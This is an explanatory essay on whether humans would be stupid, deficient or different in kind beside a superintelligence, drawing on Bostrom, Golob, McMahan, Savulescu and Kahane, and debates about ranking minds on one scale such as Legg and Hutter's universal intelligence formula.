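# Are humans stupid compared with a far more capable AI, or different in kind?

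## The question and the comparisons behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which shaped much of the later debate about artificial intelligence (AI). No system yet meets it, so people describe one by comparison. They suggest that humans would be to a superintelligence what ants, earthworms or chimpanzees are to humans, or what small children are to adults.

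People use the child and ant comparisons interchangeably, although they imply very different things. A four-year-old cannot follow a proof in algebra, but most will manage one within fifteen years, given ordinary schooling. No experience or teaching could bring an ant any closer to doing so. If humans are like the child, they lack time and instruction, but if they are like the ant, more of either would not help. Even the child comparison is less comforting than it looks, because a child's brain is still growing and an adult's is not.

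Bostrom uses children to make another point, about maturity and restraint. He compares humanity, faced with the prospect of superintelligence, to small children with a bomb, and adds that "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". The same worry would apply to very clever children. The book's comparison with gorillas is about power. The fate of gorillas now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do, and Bostrom expects the fate of humans to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. That could be true whether humans were only somewhat less capable than the machine or a different sort of mind altogether.

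Some comparisons are between humans. A medieval lord watching a modern technologist make gunpowder would not understand the process, even though the lord's brain is as good as the technologist's. A few months of chemistry lessons would teach him most of what he was missing.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) invited readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would yield a single human insight. Because the speedup gives the dog only more time, anyone who answers no must think the dog lacks something that time cannot supply. They can then wonder whether humans lack something similar.

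### DragonGod's question

In September 2022, DragonGod, a user of LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI, published a post titled "Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid?" It began with the comparisons to ants and earthworms. People who made them seemed to believe that humans are incredibly far from the peak of attainable intelligence, which DragonGod did not find obvious. DragonGod accepted that a superintelligence might well think faster than a person, hold more in mind at once and forget less, but asked whether there was anything beyond that. A commenter sharpened the question, asking whether an AI could "think a thought that no human could ever understand", even given a billion years.

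DragonGod answered no, reasoning that the human brain seems to be a universal learner, a mind that could learn anything any other mind could, given enough time and external aids. If that is right, humans and a superintelligence differ in degree, since both have this capacity and the superintelligence has more of it. If it is wrong, the superintelligence may have some capacity that humans lack altogether, which would be a difference in kind.

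The respondent who supplied the wording also thought that the answer made no practical difference, at least for anyone worried about the dangers of AI. An advantage in quantity can be enough to defeat an opponent. Another reply gave the example of error rates. Someone who makes a mistake in 5% of steps will complete a hundred-step plan without a mistake about six times in a thousand. If the error rate falls to 0.000001%, the same plan goes wrong about once in a million attempts. Plans that were hopeless become routine without any new kind of thought. So DragonGod's question, which is about what sort of minds humans have, is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI would be.

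It is also older than 2022. In *Genius dogs*, a message to an email list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. His half-joking answer was yes in both cases. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out any computation that a machine can, by following a program one simple step at a time, and Bostrom reckoned that dogs could do the same. In his scheme, a trainer teaches twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights with a push of the paw, which covers the basic operations of a computer. Engineers then copy the poodles' brains into an enormous machine and feed them instructions from a virtual tape. Any one dog will eventually get bored and make mistakes, so the majority vote of the twenty counts as the output. If the program on the tape simulated a human genius, the system would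 produce works of genius.

No poodle in the dog house would understand any of them. Bostrom's joke shows that the answer to the question depends heavily on what "understand" means. A mind can carry out every step of a computation without knowing what the computation is about. So although humans could work through a superintelligence's reasoning line by line on paper, this does not yet show that they could think its thoughts.

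### Three ways to be more intelligent

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, which takes more than skill at examinations. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, describes it as a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. A chess program beats every human at chess and a pocket calculator beats every human at long division, but neither is a superintelligence, because neither can do much else.

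*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. These correspond fairly well to the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in the book: speed, collective and quality.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain that thinks as the brain does, running ten thousand times as fast as the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that rate amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world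 would seem very slow to it, so it would gain least where it had to wait for an experiment to finish. Any thought it had would be one the original person could also have reached by living and working long enough.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together do far better, over a wide range of general domains, than any thinking system that exists today. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), an earlier paper by Bostrom, did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, so he later widened the idea to include the collective form.

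It is also the form people understand best, since firms and academic fields already exist, but the experience with them is not wholly encouraging. PhilGoetz, commenting under *Superintelligence 5*, pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, while today's far larger population has not produced proportionally more Newtons. PhilGoetz blamed organisation, because a scientific community can notice and absorb only so much good work, however many people produce it. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Both explanations may be partly true, and under either one, adding people yields a less than proportional increase in major discoveries.

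That leaves quality superintelligence, the form DragonGod's question is about. Bostrom defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively, and concedes that the notion is murky because nobody has met a mind above the human range. His main illustration is that a quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence surpasses that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that neither speed nor numbers can fully account for the gap between those animals and us. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, orderly societies but invent very little. Something about the design of the human brain must therefore help explain the gap.

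People with congenital amusia are a second illustration. They cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, but may be normal in most other respects. Musical ability therefore seems to need its own circuitry as well as general brainpower. If so, there may be other talents for which no human has the circuitry, and which nobody misses because nobody has ever had them. Bostrom supposes that gaining a new set of mental faculties as useful as those behind complex language would make humans superintelligent.

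This is suggestive, but it leaves DragonGod's question open. *Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as able to carry out intellectual tasks "that humans just can't in practice". "In practice" could mean that humans would need ten thousand years and a better memory, or that no amount of either would be enough. Bostrom's definition covers both. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom suggested that qualitative advantages, such as better architectures and learning algorithms, might matter even more than processing power and memory. But a better learning algorithm could reach the same ideas from fewer examples, which would again be a difference of degree.

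Each of the three forms of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. A speed superintelligence, for example, could use the thousand years of thinking it fits into a working day to design a better kind of mind. Bostrom concludes that all three have the same "indirect reach", however much they differ in what they can do directly. In this sense, humans who build a superintelligence can indirectly reach whatever it can. But that doesn't mean they understand what it understands, just as hiring a tutor doesn't give a student everything the tutor knows. DragonGod's question is therefore worth asking only about what people could come to understand without becoming a different kind of mind.

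### What there is to go on in December 2026

When Vinge and Bostrom first wrote about this question, they could compare humans only with animals and imagined machines. People can now also compare themselves with real AI systems. The strongest systems of December 2026 outperform most human experts on many tasks, especially in mathematics and programming. They are uneven elsewhere and tend to do worse on open-ended work that is hard to check quickly, so they fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But people in some fields already work beside a system stronger than they are, and can try to learn from it.

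When an AI finds a result that escaped mathematicians for generations, the success alone does not show how the AI surpassed them. It might think much as they do but have had many more hours to spend on the problem, since current systems read far faster than people and developers often run many copies as a team. It might also think in a way that no mathematician does. The better test is whether human experts can then learn to understand the result and use it themselves.

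### Two questions

DragonGod's title is about stupidity, while most of the post is about reach, and these need separate answers.

The first question is whether "deficit" is the right word for what humans would lack beside a superintelligence. A deficit is a lack measured against a standard that a thing is supposed to meet, and it is far from clear what sets the standard here. People usually call one another stupid by comparison with other people, but Bostrom writes that, from a less parochial point of view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds". Elsewhere in the book, he writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since they filled that niche by getting there first. That remark compares humans with what evolution might have produced, which they have no evident duty to match. Bostrom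 is aware of this difficulty. When he ranks animal intelligence below human, he notes that a zebrafish has a mind very well suited to its own needs, and that the ranking holds for tasks that matter to humans.

The second question is whether a superintelligence could think or do anything that is inaccessible in kind to humans, meaning that no amount of time, tools or teaching would make it possible for them without changing them into another sort of mind. Unlike the first question, this one does not depend on a choice of standard.

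Whether humans are stupid compared with a far more capable AI does not settle whether they differ from it in kind, or vice versa. An adult who never learned to read, in a society that depends on writing, has a clear deficit, which a teacher can usually correct. No teacher could get an ant to do algebra, but hardly anyone would say something was wrong with the ant.

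## When an inability counts as stupidity or a deficit

Calling people stupid is different from saying they don't know or can't do something. A medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder is ignorant. A student who solves every problem on an exam but needs six hours instead of three is slow. Someone who forgets to carry a one when adding has made an error, and someone who can't see ultraviolet light has an inability. People loosely call most of these "stupid", but none of them has to involve stupidity. Even if a machine knew more than any human, worked faster and made fewer errors, humans might still not be stupid.

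In *A New Theory of Stupidity*, the philosopher Sacha Golob tries to define stupidity. He begins with Immanuel Kant, who thought it was a lack of judgment, the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a general rule. Kant's examples are learned people, such as a physician who may know many excellent rules about disease but fail to see which of them applies to a patient. Kant called someone who can't grasp many rules in the first place a simpleton, and thought such a person need not be stupid. He also thought that stupidity had no cure, because a teacher could only offer another rule about how to apply the first one, and the pupil would need judgment to apply that rule too.

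Healthy humans have judgment in Kant's sense, and building a better AI wouldn't change that. There might be some subject in which people could recite a machine's rules perfectly and still be unable to recognise a case of them. They would then be stupid about that subject. Kant's regress shows that more rules wouldn't help them, which suggests that they would stay so, but it doesn't rule out that they could learn from examples and years of practice, as medical students also do on the wards.

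Golob turns Kant's idea round. In his view, stupid people have trouble getting from the particular case to a suitable general concept, so they lack the concepts that the job requires. His main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915. Another general, Sir Ian Hamilton, supposedly remarked that Haig thought of the trenches as "mobile operations at the halt". Haig had trained in cavalry warfare, and if Hamilton was right, he went on thinking in its terms about a war in which nothing moved. (Golob leaves it to historians whether Hamilton was right.)

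On Golob's definition, a person or group is stupid with respect to a goal if they use a concept that undermines their own pursuit of it, and do so because they have no better concept or can barely use the better one they have. If Haig had understood trench warfare but stuck to the old ideas because they left him more free time, he would have been negligent rather than stupid, and the army could have solved the problem by appointing someone more diligent. The mathematician John Allen Paulos, who lost vast sums on the stock market, was certainly foolish, but whether he was stupid depends on why he kept buying. Golob uses a separate word, "dumbness", for a lack of the processing power that IQ tests measure, and many of the officers who shared Haig's outlook were highly intelligent.

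This definition fits humans beside a superior AI better than Kant's does, though only partly. Suppose that biologists keep failing to cure a disease because they sort its causes into the wrong categories, and that an AI has the right ones. The biologists are stupid with respect to that goal, but they were just as stupid before the AI existed. The AI may change whether they are to blame. Golob suggests that we could excuse Aristotle for lacking the concepts of modern physics, because nobody could have expected him to have them, but still blame Haig, because some of his contemporaries had better ways of thinking about the trenches. Once an AI can teach the biologists better categories, they are in Haig's position.

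Whether an inability counts as stupidity also depends on what the person is trying to do. Golob imagines two physicists, Jo and Tom, in a new area of quantum research for which nobody has adequate concepts. Jo hopes to make small advances that others can build on, while Tom wants to grasp the fundamental nature of the phenomenon. In Golob's view, only Tom is being stupid. By the same reasoning, a person who sets out to understand everything a superintelligence does might be stupid, while a person who only wants it to fix a boiler is not.

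Golob sees no reason in principle why people could not correct this sort of stupidity, since they can usually acquire new concepts. If there were concepts that no human could ever acquire, humans who needed them would still technically meet his definition. But "stupid" would then name a brute incapacity, which he wanted to keep separate from stupidity. Many of a machine's possible advantages over us, such as speed or a bigger memory, also have little to do with concepts or judgment. "Deficit" is the better word to test for those, because it covers any kind of lack.

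### Blind men, moles and stones

A blind man and a stone both lack sight, but we pity only the man. On Aristotle's account, the man suffers a privation because he lacks something that things of his kind naturally have at his age. The stone's lack is a mere absence. In the *Categories*, Aristotle says that a creature is toothless only if it has no teeth at the time when it should have them. A newborn baby is therefore not toothless in this sense, and a four-year-old who can't do algebra suffers no privation either.

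The *Metaphysics* discusses a harder case, the mole. Aristotle thought moles were blind by nature, so a blind mole has everything a mole should have. But animals generally see, so he allows that a mole, considered as an animal, is deprived of sight. A blind man is deprived in a different sense, because he lacks something that humans have by nature.

Humans beside a superintelligence might be in the mole's position. They would have everything that humans naturally have, but if most minds could do vastly more, they might count as deprived compared with minds in general. We can't tell from Aristotle's distinction whether to classify ourselves as humans or as minds.

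### Four items or four thousand

A healthy adult can hold about four separate items in mind at once, such as four unrelated words. If a machine could hold thousands, would the human limit be a deficit?

Most people would probably start from what is normal for the species. Humans can normally hold about four items in mind, so an ordinary person has no deficit, however many a machine can hold, while someone who can hold only one after a head injury does. Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* calls this the Species Norm Account. It counts individuals as badly off if their well-being is far below what the mental capacities typical of their species make possible. This explains why a dog can flourish while living a life that would be wretched for a person. McMahan repeats a story that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart would not turn his cat out of his favourite armchair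 because he pitied it for being a cat. Few people feel this pity, and the Species Norm Account explains why they don't need to, since a cat isn't badly off merely for having the capacities of a cat.

Comparing the human with whoever does better gives the opposite answer, a deficit of several thousand items. But by that standard, anyone who can be outperformed has a deficit, including a superintelligence once somebody builds a better one. McMahan notes that he would be better off if he could walk on walls, as flies do, but nobody thinks him unfortunate because he can't. People also don't think themselves unfortunate for not being gods.

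We need some limit on who counts in the comparison, and McMahan thinks that people usually set one by identifying with a group. He imagines waking up to find that everyone else's mental powers have increased overnight. "Relatively speaking, one would suddenly have become a moron", he writes, and it would be a real misfortune. Other people would leave the unenhanced person behind, and he would feel aggrieved at missing a benefit that all his fellows had received. But if he lived in a small colony on a distant planet and heard that everyone on Earth had become cleverer, he probably wouldn't feel unfortunate, because he would compare himself with the other colonists.

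Most people don't count AI systems among their fellows in this way, so they can lose to a machine at chess without feeling that something is wrong with them. But if implants let half the population hold thousands of items in mind, as an AI can, the other half would start to feel that their memory was deficient.

A third standard is whether the limit makes life worse, regardless of what is normal or who does better. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, propose a welfarist account. They count a stable feature of someone's body or mind as a disability if it significantly reduces that person's well-being in the circumstances, leaving aside any harm from social prejudice. The same feature can therefore be a disability in one place and an advantage in another. A tendency to store fat is useful where food is scarce and harmful where it is plentiful, and deafness would be an advantage amid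 extremely loud noise.

On this account, a four-item memory is at most a mild deficit today. People with four-item memories designed the recipes, road signs and tax forms that others use, and anyone who needs to remember more can write things down. But if machines took over drafting contracts and wrote them mainly for other machines, a contract could have thousands of clauses that make sense only when read together. People who couldn't tell what they had agreed to would sometimes lose their savings or homes. Their memory limit would then be a serious deficit, even though their brains had not changed.

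Savulescu and Kahane similarly argue that if artificial legs ever outperform natural ones, an ordinary healthy leg will be a disability for most people. They also consider a patient whose IQ falls from 160 to 140 after heart surgery. He is still in the top 2% of the population, but if the loss makes it even slightly harder to achieve his goals, the surgery has given him a minor disability. In a world where most people had an IQ of 160, the same loss would do him much more harm.

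The account does not require repairing the person. A law that contracts must be short enough for humans to follow would remove the harm just as well as a memory implant would, and Savulescu and Kahane would choose between the two on grounds such as cost, safety and justice. The harm would not by itself make the long contracts unjust. Savulescu and Kahane make the same point about deaf people, who face many difficulties because others arranged the world for people who hear, though not every such arrangement is an injustice.

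The well-being theory is flexible enough to imply that everyone has disabilities. Savulescu and Kahane accept this, and list short sight and a tendency to allergies among them. Others find the theory too broad. The paper *Disability as Inability* criticises it and treats disabilities as particular kinds of inability, which allows very common inabilities not to count. A memory limit that every human shares might not count as a disability on this account. Barnes (2009) defends the view that disability is a way of being different and is in no way sub-optimal. Anyone who accepts that about differences between people would want a separate argument before agreeing that humans are worse off for being different from a machine.

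In a note, Savulescu and Kahane discuss Ashley, a girl born with a severe brain impairment. They are unsure whether the impairment counts as a disability if she could not have existed without it and removing it would not make *her* better off. Something similar may be true of the deepest human limits. A better memory might leave a person much the same, but if a limit could be removed only by turning the person into another sort of mind, it is hard to say who would be better off.

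### The Superchimp

McMahan thinks the species standard fails even for animals, though it looks like the safest of the three because it counts no healthy human as deficient, whatever machines can do. He imagines a chimpanzee, the Superchimp, which genetic engineers have given the mental and emotional capacities of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. By the species standard, it is now no worse off than they are, but it has surely suffered a misfortune, just as a human who lost as much would have.

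In a second version of the story, Superchimps breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. This changes what is normal for the species, so the ordinary chimpanzees become unfortunate, although their own lives are exactly as they were. Classifying the Superchimps as a new species would avoid this result, but if a large inherited improvement is enough to make a new species, a large inherited impairment should be too, and humans with such an impairment would no longer be human. McMahan finds this unacceptable, and anyone attracted to the species standard probably would too.

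McMahan's *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, a later essay, adds that the human norm moves as humans evolve. If our distant ancestors had much simpler minds than ours, each improvement since they died has made their lives look worse by comparison. Age also poses a problem. If the norm is a healthy adult, all babies are badly off. Using a separate norm for each age avoids this, but it also means that the mental decline normal in extreme old age is no longer a misfortune.

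McMahan suggests instead assessing misfortune by the individual's own capacities. Individuals are badly off if their well-being falls far short of what would be possible with the highest capacities they have had, or the highest they were born with the potential to develop. A normal baby doesn't count as badly off, because it hasn't yet had the chance to develop those capacities. This account gives the right answer about the injured Superchimp. Under it, humans also suffer no misfortune by holding only four items in mind, since nobody is born with the potential to hold thousands. McMahan thinks it would be good to become a higher sort of being, but doesn't think it is a misfortune to stay the same sort.

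That works only if we know what someone's potential includes, and McMahan admits that he can't define its limits. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that people born with defective eyes had the potential to see. If surgeons could routinely enlarge a human memory, we might say the same about memory, and then everyone who hadn't had the operation would have unrealised potential. In practice, the individual standard could change with technology almost as much as the welfarist one does.

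### The "stupidest possible" species

Bostrom's remark that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization is best understood as the conclusion of an argument about timing, which other people have made in slightly different forms. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A species needs some minimum of intelligence to start a civilization.
2. Our ancestors began below that minimum, and their intelligence rose gradually over millions of years.
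3. They started civilizations almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as they reached it.
4. Human intelligence has barely changed since then.

If all four are true, humans are still close to the minimum.

One reply to DragonGod's post compared humans to the first amphibian with primitive lungs, which could crawl up the beach to catch insects but do little else on land. Later animals became far better at living there. The reply argued that humans have essentially the minds they had 20,000 years ago, while hominids only slightly less intelligent went for millions of years without building a city. A comment under *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay, quotes a saying that humans are "as stupid as they can be while still taking over the world", since otherwise they would have done it earlier. The commenter applies this to whatever gave humans their advantage, including language, and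 concludes that we probably have a primitive version of it, so this form of the argument doesn't depend on the advantage being intelligence.

The usual form of the argument assumes a minimum level of intelligence for starting a civilization, but that minimum is vaguer than it looks. A few unusually gifted people seem to make most of the major advances, which everyone else copies. A large population with a wide spread of ability might therefore start a civilization at a lower average intelligence than a small, uniform one, so there may be no single level at which a species becomes capable of starting one.

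The claim about timing is easier to check. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, another online essay, argues that climate, crops and diet explain when civilization began, with no need for a recent improvement in brains. A city needs food that keeps through bad years, which in practice meant grain and dry storage. The Fertile Crescent had an unusual variety of suitable grasses, and its climate became stable about 12,000 years ago, when the last glacial period ended. Farming also began independently in at least ten parts of the world within a few thousand years. It would be an odd coincidence if people in all those places had become clever enough at the same time, but a change in climate could have affected them all.

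Nobody built a city during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. *How minimal is our intelligence?* offers an explanation based on diet rather than intelligence. The brain needs a particular fatty acid, which people originally got from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa. About 80,000 years ago they acquired a gene that let them make it from other foods, so they could move to drier places, including the Fertile Crescent.

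Even if this is right, it weakens the argument only slightly. Humans would have been clever enough for civilization perhaps 100,000 years before they had one, but that delay is less than 2% of the roughly seven million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Unless intelligence rose unusually fast during the delay, humans are still near the minimum needed for civilization, though "the stupidest possible" is an exaggeration.

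The argument therefore gives good reason to think that intelligence greater than ours is possible. Human intelligence didn't have to reach its limit before the first cities could appear, and Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that we have reached "the apex of cognitive effectiveness attainable in a biological system". A machine has fewer physical limits, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on the energy a person gets from food.

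We don't know how far intelligence can improve beyond the human level. The first eyes could do little more than tell light from dark, and later eyes were enormously better, but a light-sensitive cell in the human eye can already respond to a single photon, the faintest light there is. Intelligence may have a similar limit, either just above our level or far beyond it, and we can't infer which from the date of the first city. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that much of our lead over other animals may come from language, and that this step may be unrepeatable, in which case we should expect AI to reach genius but not godlike intelligence.

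It also doesn't follow that humans fall short of a standard of their own. Someone who barely passes a driving test can still drive. The argument has no bearing on us by the species standard, and it implies a deficit by the comparative standard only if we identify with a group of species that never existed, which would be a strange comparison to make.

The argument that humans are only just intelligent enough to start a civilization might show that we have a deficit by the welfarist standard. *How minimal is our intelligence?* attributes another version of the argument to the writer Gwern, who suggested that it is no surprise if civilization presents us with problems we find hard. A species that could solve them easily could probably have started a civilization earlier, when it was less intelligent, and would have faced the problems then. If so, people live in surroundings that they were only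 just clever enough to create, and some of them are worse off because nobody is clever enough to manage those surroundings well. That would be a deficit in Savulescu and Kahane's sense, and humans would have had it long before AI existed.

All of these versions treat intelligence as one quantity, so early hominids, modern humans and future machines can be ranked on a single scale.

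## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Calling humans less intelligent than a machine assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence. This may be a modest assumption for two particular minds, but a single scale requires more because it has to rank every pair. For example, either a dog is more intelligent than an octopus, the octopus is more intelligent, or they are equally intelligent, and the same must hold for a chess program and a poet. A graph of AI's intelligence growing exponentially requires even more, because its vertical axis needs units.

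### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, drew the best-known picture of such a scale. He argues in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people usually imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, because humans are the only minds they deal with socially. Yudkowsky redraws the line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, and a long empty stretch to the right. He puts the idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. A chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the genius, and both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

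Bostrom adopted the comparison in his 2014 book. He suggests that the village idiot is probably closer in intelligence to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, as *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) notes. If the human range is this narrow, an AI that improves at a steady rate could cross it quickly and seem to have made a sudden jump. People who think the range fills most of the scale would then be wrong to expect the AI to spend a long time between the idiot's level and Einstein's.

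The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized computers, though he admits that fiction is not evidence. A simpler explanation may be that the two men were comparing different things. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, which are very similar in any two humans. If Hofstadter was thinking of achievements in physics, Einstein is far from almost everyone else.

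Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, finds the same thing in football. The best players can be orders of magnitude ahead in earnings and championships, but Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast as an average professional or kick the ball ten times as hard. So the distance between two people on a scale depends on what the scale measures.

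### The case against the line

Some critics think minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, compares such a ranking to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish led to reptiles, reptiles to mammals, and mammals to us. That ladder was a mistake, because every species alive today has been evolving for equally long, and Kelly thinks ranking intelligence this way is a mistake too. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human. On this view, intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

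Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine built for every job will lose to a specialised machine at each one. That may well be true, but humans aren't specialised machines either. A general system could lose to a chess program at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic, and still beat every human at both. Kelly's examples from 2017 were also mostly narrow systems, such as calculators and search engines. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* mentions that when Google released Gemini 3, it could list nineteen diverse benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, on which the model led the field.

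In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. One problem is that people keep changing what counts as human-level. Mastering chess seemed to be one of the highest intellectual achievements until a machine did it. It is also hard to say why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, and humans lack abilities too, such as sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

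Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main objection is that any single score would be arbitrary. Producing one would require listing the kinds of task, deciding how much each should count, testing a mind on all of them and combining the results. If one such recipe, Model X, gives a mind an intelligence of 3.56, they argue that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. Vision illustrates the difficulty. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this belongs in the same quantity as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would exclude a large part of what human minds do.

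IQ tests don't solve this problem. In humans, skill at puzzles may go along with broader abilities, so a short test can be used to estimate them. But a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can get an above-average IQ score without the other abilities that would usually come with it in a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes within the same area. An image classifier might label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On a single scale, that mistake would put the classifier far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see the mistake as a blind spot, like the ones that optical illusions reveal in people. By the same reasoning,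 one brilliant result doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

They also expect humans to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. This forecast doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. A different architecture makes it likely that an AI's abilities will be uneven, but they could be very uneven and still exceed ours in every area.

### Three families of task

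A small example shows how far the charge of arbitrariness applies. Suppose there are only three families of task, and an examiner marks performance on each out of ten.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Practical judgment | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| System S | 10 | 9 | 3 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| System T | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

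System S leads the human if mathematics, programming and practical judgment count equally, and trails if practical judgment counts for 60%. If mathematics and programming share the remaining weight equally, the two tie when practical judgment counts for about 54%. A mathematician could reasonably give it less weight than that, and someone looking for help with an elderly parent could reasonably give it more. Changing the units can also reverse the result. If the examiner marks practical judgment out of 100 and the others out of ten, the human's plain average is 24 and S's is about 16. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, in the case of S, to reject a single scale.

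System T beats the human in every family, so no choice of weights can put the human ahead. T dominates the human, meaning that it does at least as well on every task compared and better on some. We need only three separate comparisons to show this, without weights or a common unit. A single score can therefore be arbitrary even though humans are plainly less capable than T, and Kelly goes too far in calling the idea of "smarter than humans" meaningless.

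A single exception is enough to end dominance, though. If we added a fourth family in which the human scored 5 and T scored 4, neither would dominate the other. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, charts an imaginary superintelligence that exceeds human performance in all but three of 20 domains. It might still meet Bostrom's definition, which requires only "virtually all" domains of interest, but it wouldn't dominate us. Ranking humans above it would require weighting those three domains very heavily.

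### A formula for intelligence

Perhaps somebody could find a set of weights that isn't arbitrary. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence, settled on the familiar idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that observes and acts:

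Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a whole simulated world, that rewards the agent depending on what it does. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. Σ means that we add up the results over every environment in Legg and Hutter's set E, which contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

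The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

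The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many, and it would do badly in nearly all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. The top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Nobody can calculate exact scores either, because no program can compute K in general. Nobody knows how humans would score, but Legg and Hutter suggest that we may not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

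So it is possible to define a single number that covers all minds. But K depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. A description that is short in one language may be long in another. The difference in length between any two languages has a fixed limit, because a program can translate between them, so Legg and Hutter thought the choice hardly affected K. However, the weights are much more sensitive. If a change of language shortens an environment's description by 30 bits, that environment counts about a billion times as much.

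*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In one example, an environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. With a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short description and gets nearly all the weight, so an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. Another choice of machine can give AIXI a score close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to say which ones are natural. We could require a machine that some ordinary computer can easily imitate, but we would then have to choose the ordinary computer.

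The preference for simple environments is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of linking intelligence to decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100, although nearly all environments are more complex. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly call the formula an elegant version of Model X.

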